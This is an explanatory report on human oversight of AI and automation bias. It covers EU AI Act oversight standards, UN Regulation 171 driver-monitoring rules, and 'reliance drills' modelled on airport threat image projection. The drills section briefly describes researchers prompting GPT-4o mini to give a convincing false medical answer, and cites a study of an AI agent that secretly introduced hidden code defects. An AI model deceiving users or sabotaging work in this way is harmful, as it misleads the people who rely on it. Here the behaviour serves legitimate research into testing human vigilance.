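Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for human oversight include a "state-of-research" clause. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with research on automation bias and act on it. Preferably, the clause would cover all research on how people work with AI, including algorithm aversion and other biases. They would have liked the clause to be in the Act itself, but in 2025 they thought changing the standards was more realistic.

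The requirement would stay current with the evidence, but the evidence often conflicts. For example, the results of the experiments described earlier differ on whether users should record their own answer before seeing the AI's, so two providers could make opposite choices and both cite published research.

Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge the uncertainty and expect courts to examine who did the research and to give more weight to work independent of the industry. They also suggest that a standard could contain a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists. The "gold standard" might be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose such an expensive duty on all high-risk systems.

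As it stands, the clause would be a process requirement. An auditor could check whether the provider had reviewed the literature and given reasons for its design, but not whether the design worked.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues contrast two ways to test for compliance with Article 14. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can observe whether overseers catch the system's mistakes.

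Their sample checklist covers whether overseers have learned about their tendency to trust AI too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, includes a similar requirement in its security assessments of AI systems. An AI application must be designed so that its operators can evaluate outputs before relying on them and intervene in actions such as sending emails. Assessors look for policies and procedures, then examine the application to confirm that operators can do both.

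*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) provides more examples in a training course for engineers, ethics reviewers and others. One of the course's questions is whether there are measures to prevent users from relying too much on the system. The course also lists possible measures, such as displaying confidence scores.

The X-ray tool could satisfy all of these items fairly easily:

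| Checklist item | Source | Evidence that might satisfy an auditor | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers know about overtrust | Langer and colleagues | A signed information sheet | Process |
| Overseers have adequate training | Langer and colleagues | A certificate | Process |
| The system has a stop button | Langer and colleagues | The button works | System behaviour |
| Operators can evaluate outputs first | HITRUST | The X-ray appears beside the label | System behaviour |
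| Measures exist against over-reliance | Prégent and Grinbaum | A warning in the manual | Process |
| The system displays its confidence | Prégent and Grinbaum | A percentage beside the label | System behaviour |

A hospital could pass all six checks even if its readers accepted every wrong label. Langer and colleagues warn of this risk and add that no list can be complete, because there is no limit to how many items it could include or how detailed they could be. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

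Prégent and Grinbaum present their checklist as a reminder of issues people might overlook, not as a test of compliance. They encourage group discussion so that participants don't treat ethics as box-ticking. They tried the course in 11 sessions in 2026, with 432 participants in total, but did not measure how much people learned, so it is too early to say whether the checklist leads to better systems.

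In an empirical test, overseers might monitor a system for a fixed time while researchers record whether they notice errors, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. Researchers could also compare several designs, such as ones with different kinds of explanation. Such a test can support a user-behaviour requirement and, with suitable comparison groups, a joint-outcome requirement.

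The main disadvantage is cost. The test of a 10% limit described earlier needed 49 readers with 240 images each. At one minute per image, that is 196 hours of radiographers' time, and a comparison group without the tool would double it. Langer and colleagues add that such studies need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. The provider might have to repeat the studies after a software update or a change of staff. Small companies would find this especially hard.

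But small companies also suffer without a clear standard, because they can't tell whether they comply. Langer and colleagues note that almost any arrangement could then count as compliant. After an accident, a provider could describe whatever it had done as the best available option.

They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. This would save money, but it would miss the most worrying cases. The checklist result for the X-ray tool is clear, and it doesn't measure how many wrong labels readers accept. It would be safer to decide based on the possible harm, so that a tool that can cause a missed fracture needs a test with users even if it passes every item on the checklist.

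The test could also start small. As calculated earlier, 15 readers with 12 wrong labels each are too few to confirm reliably that a good group meets a 10% limit. But they are enough to reveal a serious problem, because a group that accepts 40% of wrong labels would almost certainly do far worse than one that accepts 10%.

### How a standard shifts the burden of proof

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The European Commission explains that if a system complies with such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the system doesn't comply.

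The presumption arises only after the Commission has checked that the standard satisfies the law's requirements and then published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which legal requirements each clause covers.

Shifting the burden of proof could matter a great deal for automation bias. If a standard required only a warning in the manual, and its annex linked this requirement to Article 14(4)(b), a provider that printed the warning would be presumed to comply. An authority that suspected widespread overreliance would then face all the problems of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. A demanding standard would have the opposite effect, because providers would need good test results to benefit from the presumption. Whether an injured person can claim compensation is a separate legal question.

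The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations responsible for them, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One measure allows them to publish a draft without a second formal vote if it wins the vote at the end of its public enquiry, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

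### The draft's clause on testing

The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. In February 2026, a single draft still covered human oversight, logging and transparency (ETUC, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2026). The committee later moved human oversight to a separate document. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry in Germany ran until 7 October.

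The full text costs from €105.20 on DIN's website, but the table of contents is public. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists two clauses on automation bias, 5.5.1 "Awareness of automation bias" and 5.5.2 "Testing for automation bias". Both begin on page 21, as does the next topic, so the two together take up less than a page. That leaves little room for a detailed test procedure, although the clauses may refer to one elsewhere.

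Other headings correspond closely to Article 14. The draft has clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, bringing the system to a safe state, and measures for the deployer to carry out. For remote biometric identification, it also has clauses on technically preventing the use of unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent of each other. Independence may be important because adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors in Skitka's experiment.

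The heading "Testing for automation bias" doesn't reveal whether there is a pass mark. This makes a big difference, because a duty to run a test is only a process requirement if every result is acceptable. The clause could take several forms, and the X-ray readers from the first example, who accepted 30% of wrong labels, would pass most of them:

| Possible requirement | Kind | Result for the X-ray tool |
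|---|---|---|
| The provider shall test users for automation bias and record the result | Process | Passes with any result |
| The system shall display a warning whenever its confidence is low | System behaviour | Passes if the warning appears |
| Users shall accept at most 10% of wrong outputs in the test | User behaviour | Fails, with 30% |
| Users shall do better with the system than without it | Joint outcome | Passes, with 890 right answers against 860 |

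Public comments on the draft could show what experts think of the clause, but few details are available. In early August 2026, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British Standards Institution's page for comments, listed four comments but did not display them. ETUC notes that all standards projects in progress are subject to confidentiality requirements. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent. Her call seems justified, because the wording of one short clause could determine what thousands of companies have to prove.

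The draft may still change considerably. On 21 October 2026, two weeks after the German enquiry closed, the European Parliament's research note listed only the quality management standard as published among the harmonised standards for the AI Act. It described the rest as still under development. The quality management draft had failed its enquiry vote in January and attracted 1,288 comments, but the finished standard was published about nine months later. If the human oversight standard took equally long, it would be published around July 2027, leaving the Commission about five months to review it before the first high-risk rules apply.

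The final standard is unlikely to contain a single limit on overreliance. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a public summary of the draft, says the standard is not specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A limit that suits X-ray reading might make no sense for exam marking. But the standard could require each provider to set limits on overreliance and underreliance for its own system, justify them and publish the test results. The provider would also have to state the test conditions, such as the X-ray readers' experience and the time per image, so that a hospital could tell whether the results applied to its own staff.

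## The UN rule on driver assistance systems

Vehicle regulators had a narrower task than the drafters of the EU's oversight standard, and their rule sets many numerical limits. UN Regulation No. 171 applies to systems that steer a vehicle and control its speed while a person remains responsible for driving. It specifies how many seconds a driver may look away before the car must give a warning, but it does not limit how often drivers may overlook the car's mistakes. Instead, it uses proxies for attention that the car can measure, mainly the driver's hand position and gaze direction.

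The regulation calls these products driver control assistance systems (DCAS). They count as Level 2, or partial automation, on a widely used scale from the engineering association SAE. The original version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect on 22 September 2024. A revision called the 01 series has been binding since 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Governments adopted a further revision, the 02 series, in June 2026.

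The car steers and controls its speed continuously, and the driver accepts its actions by not intervening, instead of accepting or rejecting a label. Overreliance here means leaving the car in control when it is about to hit something or drift out of its lane. A wrong-advice trial would have the car fail to brake for a stationary vehicle, and the driver would pass it by braking or steering in time.

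### Hands, eyes and seconds

The regulation defines driver disengagement as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan, decide and intervene safely. No sensor in a car measures all of that, so the technical clauses use two simpler observations. Drivers are "motorically disengaged" when their hands have left the steering wheel, and visually disengaged when their eyes or head point away from every area relevant to driving. The manufacturer specifies these areas, but the dashboard and instrument panel don't count.

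Above 10 km/h, the original version sets these latest times, counted from the moment the hands leave the wheel or the eyes leave the road:

| Stage | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver isn't looking away | 5 seconds |
| Stronger warning, with a sound or vibration | 15 or 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Order to take over the steering, or steering and speed, at once | Not required | 13 seconds |
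| Car begins an emergency stop | 25 or 30 seconds | 18 seconds |

A manufacturer may design the system to skip stages or act sooner. A car that can suggest lane changes for the driver to confirm must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane while it stops on a motorway.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres in the five seconds before the first eye warning, and about 650 metres before the emergency stop has to begin. So the sequence can deal with a driver who has fallen asleep on an empty road, but it is too slow to help if the car in front brakes hard just after the driver looks down.

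The time limits alone would also be easy to exploit. A driver could look at a phone for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds (the minimum for counting as attentive again), and repeat this indefinitely, with their eyes off the road 96% of the time. Manufacturers must have a strategy for such repeated glances, but the original version of the rule lets them choose it.

The rule also locks out inattentive drivers. Its original version requires the manufacturer to disable the system for the rest of the trip at least when inattention has led to more than one emergency stop. A driver could therefore ignore every warning until the car stopped itself, and then switch the system on again.

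### Taking hands off the wheel

The 01 series, printed in full in BOE, Spain's official gazette, has looser rules on hands but stricter rules on eyes. On motorways, at up to 130 km/h, the car need not prompt the driver to hold the wheel. In this hands-off mode, the first eye warning must come after 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h and after 5 seconds at 60 km/h or less. The limit changes linearly between those speeds, so at 100 km/h it is about 4.1 seconds.

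The car travels farther before the warning at high speed, even though the time limit is shorter. It covers 126 metres in 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, compared with 83 metres in 5 seconds at 60 km/h.

| | Original version | 01 series |
|---|---|---|
| Driving with hands off | Leads to a warning | Allowed on motorways up to 130 km/h |
| Looking away again after an eye warning | Manufacturer's strategy | Immediate new warning if the eyes leave the road for at least 1 of the next 2 seconds |
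| Latest trigger for a lock-out | Second emergency stop | One emergency stop, two orders to take over, or three stronger warnings within 30 minutes |
| Length of the lock-out | Until the next start | At least 30 minutes with the engine or motor on |
| Manoeuvres the car starts itself | No detailed provisions | Motorways only, and not in hands-off mode |

The 01 series also requires the design to prevent misuse that fools the sensors, such as tapping the wheel to silence a warning.

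When the car can predict that conditions will no longer allow hands-off driving, it must ask the driver at least five seconds beforehand to put their hands on the wheel. If it can't predict this, it must normally order the driver to take over, unless it keeps steering until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. The manufacturer must show the approval authority that drivers can control these sudden cases. Because this requirement concerns whether a person can take over, it comes closer to what regulators want than the warning times, which only concern whether the car notices an averted gaze.

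### A duty to avoid overreliance

The introduction to the rule's original version explains that the better the system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it to always work and to supervise it less over time. A later clause requires manufacturers to have strategies to "ensure mode awareness and avoid driver overreliance", but the next sentence says they demonstrate this by meeting the clauses on driver information, monitoring and warnings.

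In effect, a car that gives the right information and warns on time has met the duty to avoid overreliance, so the manufacturer doesn't need to show that drivers notice any particular share of the car's errors. The introduction also states that the regulation isn't intended to set requirements for drivers. The regulation's detailed requirements all cover either process, such as auditing the company's safety management, or system behaviour, such as warning after five seconds.

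The wording also affects how strictly an authority can enforce each requirement. "The system shall" means the car must always comply. "The system shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which the car can't comply. "The system shall be designed to" marks requirements that are easier to check by examining the design than by testing performance. The five-second warning uses "shall". The general duty to keep the driver engaged uses "shall be designed to", so if the car falls short in an assessment, the manufacturer can explain why and argue that the car is still free from "unreasonable risk".

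The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than in a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. This is something like a joint-outcome requirement. If drivers relied on a system so heavily that they crashed more often than without it, the system would fail this test even if all its warnings came on time. It is hard to prove whether a system passes before anyone has driven the car for long.

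The regulation is meant to prevent mode confusion, in which drivers think that a different system, or none, is controlling the car. The system must be off whenever the driver starts the car. Its status display must be clearly distinguishable from that of any automated driving system in the same vehicle. Switching it off must not automatically hand control to another system that keeps steering or driving the car. In the 01 series, the car must also show whether a request for hands on the wheel is active and whether it might start a manoeuvre by itself.

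Drivers must have free, easily accessible information about what the system can and can't do. For cars that start manoeuvres themselves, the 01 series also requires a prompt, at least once a month while the car is stationary, asking drivers to confirm that they have read and understood this information. The interval can be three months if the car can distinguish between users, and no prompt is needed for someone who has already confirmed. People often confirm that they have read things they haven't, and according to the original version's introduction, neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers understand the material.

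The regulation's text is weaker on advertising than some descriptions of it suggest. The binding clause in the Official Journal of the European Union mentions documents, videos and websites, and forbids manufacturers to mislead consumers in such material about the system's capabilities or level of automation. Only the introduction mentions marketing, advising against terms that national authorities have found misleading. Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* (2025), however, reports a duty to tell users about the system's limits through all available means, including advertising and dealerships.

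### Audits, test tracks and crash reports

To get approval, a manufacturer must pass a documentation audit and physical tests, and monitor its cars once they are on the road. The audit covers the safety concept, foreseeable misuse and the company's safety management. Its checklist includes evidence that the driver monitoring and warnings are effective, but doesn't define "effective", so a manufacturer might submit a study of how quickly drivers take over, or only measurements of how reliably the camera detects a turned head.

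The five-second warning clause is a good example of a testable requirement. An inspector could sit in the driver's seat on a test track, look down, start a stopwatch, and fail the car if no warning came within five seconds. However, the warning clauses set no limit on false alarms. A car that warned constantly could pass them, and its drivers could still learn to ignore the warnings or leave the system off.

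Other tests check whether the car avoids collisions, for example with a stationary vehicle or a pedestrian, without the driver's help. The manufacturer declares the maximum speed at which the car can handle each situation and provides evidence that the car succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The authority then runs each basic test at least twice. If one of the two runs fails, the authority repeats the test once, and the car passes if it succeeds in two of the three runs.

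This is a light check on the manufacturer's figure. A car that succeeds 90% of the time would pass about 97% of the time (0.9² + 2 × 0.9² × 0.1), and one that succeeds 70% of the time would pass about 78% of the time. The authority can ask for more runs and must also check the car in real traffic. It must look at some situations in which the car reaches its limits and the driver has to take control, but the audit rules don't specify how many drivers should take part or how many may react too late.

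After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority as soon as practical when it learns of a serious crash with the system on, or switched on within the previous five seconds. A crash counts as serious if someone needs medical care or if, for example, an airbag goes off. At least once a year the manufacturer also reports:

- the number of these crashes
- the number of equipped vehicles and the distance they covered with the system active
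- the number of times a car began an emergency stop because its driver didn't respond
- the number of times the system switched itself off, with the cause
- the share of distance driven with the driver's chosen speed above the detected limit

The emergency stops are the closest item in this list to a count of overreliance. If they rose from two to six per million kilometres after a software update, the authority would have good reason to ask whether drivers had become less attentive or the camera had become better at detecting inattention. The list leaves out ordinary eye warnings and near misses in which a driver braked at the last moment, although these would be far more frequent and would give an earlier signal.

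Crash data could show whether a system increases risk, but only after cars have driven very far with it. Suppose manual drivers have one serious crash per 10 million kilometres on similar roads. Cars using the system would have to cover about 30 million kilometres without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that they were no riskier. A large manufacturer's fleet can cover that distance, but cars on a test track can't.

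Authorities also need to see one another's data. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes an addition to the 01 series with guidance on sharing incident information through a common database. All 41 parties present voted for it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, wants much more. It complains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the EU has no central agency to monitor these crashes, whereas manufacturers in the United States must report them to a federal regulator that can order recalls.

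### Watching the road and reacting too late

Regulators want a driver who notices that the car is making a mistake and corrects it. Trent Victor, Emma Tivesten and colleagues tested whether drivers do this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), which reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the drivers had to intervene.

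Reminders to supervise the car kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the car's limits didn't prevent these crashes either. The researchers concluded that drivers also have to understand that they need to act, and that some had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

Under Regulation No. 171, a driver with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel counts as engaged, so the car does not need to give a warning. The experiment supports monitoring, because warnings can change where people look, which should prevent some crashes. But it also shows that a system that passes every eye and hand test may still have drivers who react too late. The 28% figure applies only to one kind of surprise on a closed track, and with 76 drivers the true rate could be between about 19% and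 39%.

The regulation's introduction acknowledges this gap, stating that driver monitoring can't currently assess "cognitive disengagement" directly. The 01 series does contain an indirect measure, a warning when the driver's gaze hasn't moved for a significant time. This makes sense because people thinking about something else tend to stare at the centre of the road and check their surroundings less. But the clause lets the manufacturer decide how long that time is, and a daydreaming driver whose eyes move normally wouldn't trigger the warning.

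A direct requirement could read: "After 30 minutes of faultless assisted driving, at most 5% of drivers shall hit a stationary car to which the system does not respond." Each driver could take part only once, since a second obstacle would not surprise them. If 59 drivers took part and none crashed, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the crash rate was below 5%. The test would take about 30 hours of assisted driving, far less than the 196 hours of reading in the X-ray test.

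As with the X-ray readers, a fairer test would need more people, because drivers with a true crash rate of 1% would have only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a crash. It would also need a comparison group without the system. Half an hour on a track can't reproduce the trust drivers build over months of commuting, but a test with just 20 drivers would almost certainly reveal a crash rate as high as 28%.

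Surveys are cheaper but provide less evidence about reliance. *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, found that 69% of drivers used adaptive cruise control frequently or all the time. They praised its reliability, and the report links their high satisfaction to high trust. This fits the regulation's warning that drivers come to trust good systems, but it doesn't show whether these drivers would notice a failure. Adaptive cruise control is also simpler than DCAS because it manages speed and distance but not steering.

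### Ratings by Euro NCAP and US insurers

Organisations that rate cars can go beyond the legal minimum, and they publish results that buyers can compare. The European safety programme Euro NCAP examines both how well an assisted car drives and how well it keeps its driver involved. An assisted-driving protocol from Euro NCAP includes separate assessments of driver monitoring, the detection of hands on the wheel, and the displays that show whether the system is active.

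In the scheme Euro NCAP introduced in 2020, a car's score for technical assistance could not count for more than its score for driver engagement, so making the car drive better earned no extra credit unless the manufacturer also kept the driver involved. This is a fairly neat way to address the overreliance that better systems encourage, but the engagement score still depends on displays, information and monitoring, not on how many drivers catch an error.

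In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, rated one of 14 partial automation systems acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. For a good rating, a system had to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, give several kinds of quickly escalating alerts, and slow the car if the driver didn't respond. It then had to stay unavailable for the rest of the drive, which is stricter than the original version of the UN rule, which allowed a second emergency stop. The driver also had to start or confirm every automated lane change.

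The last criterion conflicts with the direction the UN rule is taking. A car that overtakes without asking the driver can be approved under the 01 series but would lose credit under the 2024 IIHS criteria. Neither the regulation nor the ratings establish which approach leads to fewer crashes, because both are based on the car's design and warnings.

### The 2026 amendments

The 02 series allows a car to start manoeuvres itself in more situations. According to ETSC, cars could do this hands-off on motorways and with the driver's hands on the wheel on all other roads, including in cities. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) adds that the proposal strengthens driver monitoring and warnings. A UN working party endorsed the proposal in January, and according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), the responsible committee adopted it in June. Parties have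 six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the amendments can't become binding before late December 2026.

ETSC objects that looking towards the road doesn't guarantee that a driver is mentally ready to act. It argues that people are bad at supervising a machine for long periods, and that they become less attentive as systems become more capable. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, ETSC's automation specialist, Mütze, had earlier called for a ban on both features at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. The experiment with the unexpected obstacle supports the claim about readiness, but it is weaker evidence against hands-off driving in particular, because the drivers who crashed had kept their hands on the wheel.

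Under the regulation, the driver remains responsible even for a manoeuvre the car started. As part of the same objection, ETSC considers this unreasonable when a driver may have only a split second to intervene. National courts can divide liability differently, as a US jury did after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

Supporters see the regulation as a way to bring systems already on the market under common rules. Connected Automated Driving's summary credits it with improving safety through mandatory warnings, allowing for new technology and helping European manufacturers sell abroad. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, contributed to the regulation and welcomed it. Another argument for hands-off driving is that a camera watching the eyes will detect a driver who reads a message while holding the wheel, but a sensor in the wheel won't. This is a good reason to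 monitor the eyes, but a car could do that and still require hands on the wheel.

At the January meeting, China's representative asked whether any evidence showed that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments answered that each new series added uses and wasn't meant to fix the previous one's faults. This didn't answer the question, since new uses should depend on how drivers have coped with the existing ones. The working party's chair said that he expected the regulation to improve safety and invited delegations to send data. Norway was also concerned that the new features might bring assistance too close to automated driving, in which the car handles the whole task.

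Manufacturers want hands-off driving allowed on more roads. In May their international association, OICA, proposed a category of "highway-like" roads (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). These would have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and a barrier or other physical separation between directions, but pedestrians and cyclists could still use them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that China's expert found the concept incompatible with the country's road classification, while Norway's asked what safety benefit it would bring. The working party sent amended supplements to the original version and the 01 series to a vote in November 2026.

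## Planted errors in everyday work

A usability test or a test-track experiment lasts a few hours, but people use the same AI tool for months or years. An organisation could check whether its staff still catch the tool's mistakes by secretly planting a few in the AI assistance they receive during everyday work. Rosco Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. Staff who reject the planted mistakes pass, and the organisation flags those who accept one as possibly over-reliant.

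### Designing a drill

Hunter and colleagues say that people over-rely on AI when they try to follow its advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. The planted mistake must therefore make the AI's answer worse than the user's own would have been. If any error could harm a patient, a small one is enough. If speed also matters, a quick, slightly wrong answer may be better than a slow, perfect one. Managers then have to decide how large an error outweighs the time saved. If they can't decide, they can plant errors of different sizes. Missing an obvious error is stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a subtle one.

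An investigator can plant an error by editing the AI's output by hand or by instructing a language model to mislead the user. In one example, researchers gave GPT-4o mini an exam question about a breathless patient with an unusual heart sound. The model usually answers correctly that the patient has a hole in the wall between two heart chambers. When told to make a false answer as convincing as possible, it attributed the symptoms to a narrowed heart valve and added a plausible explanation.

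The proposal's main example is an AI assistant that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. In perhaps one of every thousand drafts, the assistant would include a small but important medical error:

- **Safeguards:** The email system blocks outgoing messages during the drill. Managers choose times that avoid emergencies, and doctors can suspend drills when a patient needs an immediate reply.
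- **Pass or fail:** A doctor who reports the error passes. A doctor who tries to send the email fails and hears about the mistake immediately.
- **Follow-up:** Investigators check that the drill has harmed nobody and discuss it with the doctor. Repeated failures lead from a warning to a course. If many doctors fail, the hospital might add more checks or even stop using the AI.

These safeguards work because most emails can wait. Drills are riskier when decisions are rushed or irreversible. Hunter and colleagues would never run one in live nuclear command and control. They would use a training environment, which is safer but reveals less about how people behave at work.

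Reliance drills appear to be untested in the workplace. Hunter and colleagues report no results but outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work without AI and another with it. A third group would use the same AI but also get one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. The trial could show whether a drill makes people more careful for the rest of the hour, but not whether the effect lasts for months.

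ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar check for people who review automated decisions. It lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option but does not require it.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have planted fictional threats for decades, but the idea is older. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

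Threat image projection (TIP) adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect a prohibited item, and a message tells them whether the system had planted one. If it had, they inspect the bag again without the planted image. Some systems instead show a prepared image of a whole different bag. The software records every hit and miss.

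Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require threat image projection (TIP). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) is more flexible and lets screeners do their regular image training on the job with TIP, in a classroom or on a computer. An airport that chooses TIP for this training needs a library of at least 6,000 images showing 1,500 different threat articles, and the system must give no hint that it is about to plant an image. The regulation also requires an evaluation of each screener every six months.

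GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by Congress's watchdog, describes stricter follow-up in the United States. Airport security directors had to check TIP results every month and send screeners who scored below a secret target for more training. But in fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP data. Officials blamed this partly on new X-ray machines that ran with TIP switched off. If drills are required, someone therefore has to check that they take place.

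In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. The screeners' average detection rate was below 90% in the first two and a half years and rose during the study. They may have become more skilled or started to recognise the images.

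The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found 79% of these, a lower share than they found of the planted images. Screeners who did better with TIP also did better in these covert tests, so TIP can help identify weaker screeners. However, a screener who spots 90% of planted weapons probably won't spot 90% of real ones.

TIP differs from a reliance drill because the screener is looking for weapons, not checking an AI's answer. EU rules allow "auto clear" software to approve simple bags without showing them to a screener, but the software must not clear an image that contains a planted weapon, so TIP doesn't test whether people would catch the software's mistakes.

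### Missing what rarely appears

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when about 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one, so they also raised fewer false alarms. They decided more quickly that an image had no target, and looked at fewer objects.

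TIP is partly meant to counter this by making weapons seem more common. It therefore changes the behaviour it measures, and screeners might miss more real weapons if the airport switched it off.

An AI tool's mistakes are also rare targets. If the X-ray tool's error rate fell from 5% to 1%, readers might catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. This is only a plausible extension, because the experiments concerned visual search, not AI advice. If it holds, a hospital can't assume its readers' overreliance rate will stay the same when the tool improves.

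Planting one error in a thousand emails would hardly change how often doctors see mistakes, so it would probably do less to keep them alert than TIP does for screeners.

### Testing the staff or the system

Hunter and colleagues flag the person who accepts a planted error, but the cause may be the display or the working conditions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the work of an AI agent that operated a computer missed small but important errors when a wordy display listed the agent's steps. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. As for working conditions, CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from an aviation security research centre, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

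Someone can fail a drill without being careless. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people as they completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants who missed defects were often very confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem, and others misread evidence of it. A warning to be more careful might not help a user who checks every output in the wrong way.

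The pattern of failures can indicate the cause:

| Pattern | Probable cause | Who should act first |
|---|---|---|
| Most readers accept the same planted errors | The errors are very subtle, or the screen hides the evidence | Provider |
| Readers accept more errors late in busy shifts | Workload or tiredness | Deployer |
| One reader accepts far more than colleagues on similar shifts | That reader's skill or way of checking | Deployer and reader |

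US officials could re-examine a TIP image that screeners often missed, in case it was unrealistically difficult. This is fair to the staff, but if an organisation removed every planted error that people missed, everyone would pass the test.

### Realism, consent and suspicion

In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners rated a sample of TIP images and judged that 24% had visible artefacts and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. Mistakes in text are also hard to fake. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in ten scientific papers to test AI reviewers. Their first attempt failed, and they found they had to delete passages as well as insert mistakes.

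Organisations can check planted errors before using them. In *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers chose the sounder of two experiment designs, an original and a version with a planted flaw, without knowing which was which. They then saw the flaw and judged whether it was fair and consequential. A hospital could have experienced readers vet its planted errors in the same way.

Drills deceive people at work, so staff should at least know that they take place and what happens to the results. The screeners in the European study knew that TIP was monitoring them, but not when it would plant a weapon. Employees can't always freely refuse to take part, especially since some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP results. Hunter and colleagues also worry that constantly expecting a trick could make staff anxious, or that some would avoid drills by using unmonitored AI tools.

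A test result means little if staff know exactly when the test is coming. US airports used local role players to carry prohibited items through security. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the earlier local tests. According to GAO, officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret.

Feedback can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that if screeners see threats only through TIP, they may assume a bag is safe once the system says it planted nothing. Similarly, a doctor who reports a suspicious AI answer and reads "this was not a drill" might conclude that the answer is right. The message should tell the doctor that the answer may still be wrong.

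Staff who expect planted errors may also start rejecting correct output. TIP as used in the European study couldn't detect this, because the system recorded no usable data on false alarms. A hospital would need to compare how often readers reject correct labels before and after the drills begin.

### A requirement for the X-ray tool

It would be safer to run a drill by adding old X-rays to the reader's list than by reversing the tool's label on a new patient's X-ray. The reader could base a real diagnosis on a reversed label. The tool is also wrong 5% of the time, so one in 20 reversed labels would be right. Adding old X-rays would resemble how some TIP systems show prepared images of whole bags. The right answer is already known from a later scan, and no patient is waiting for the result. The old X-rays would have to look current, or readers would recognise them.

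A requirement could then read:

"In every three-month period, hospitals using the tool shall plant errors in about one of every 200 X-rays that each radiographer reads. They shall plant at least 900 errors, 15 for each of at least 60 radiographers. Each planted error shall be an old X-ray that the tool mislabelled and that a panel read correctly without the tool. Radiographers shall accept no more than one in 15 planted errors. If they accept more, the provider shall find and correct the cause, and a second radiographer shall check every X-ray read with the tool until radiographers meet this limit in a later drill. Any radiographer who accepts four or more of the 15 shall receive private feedback and training."

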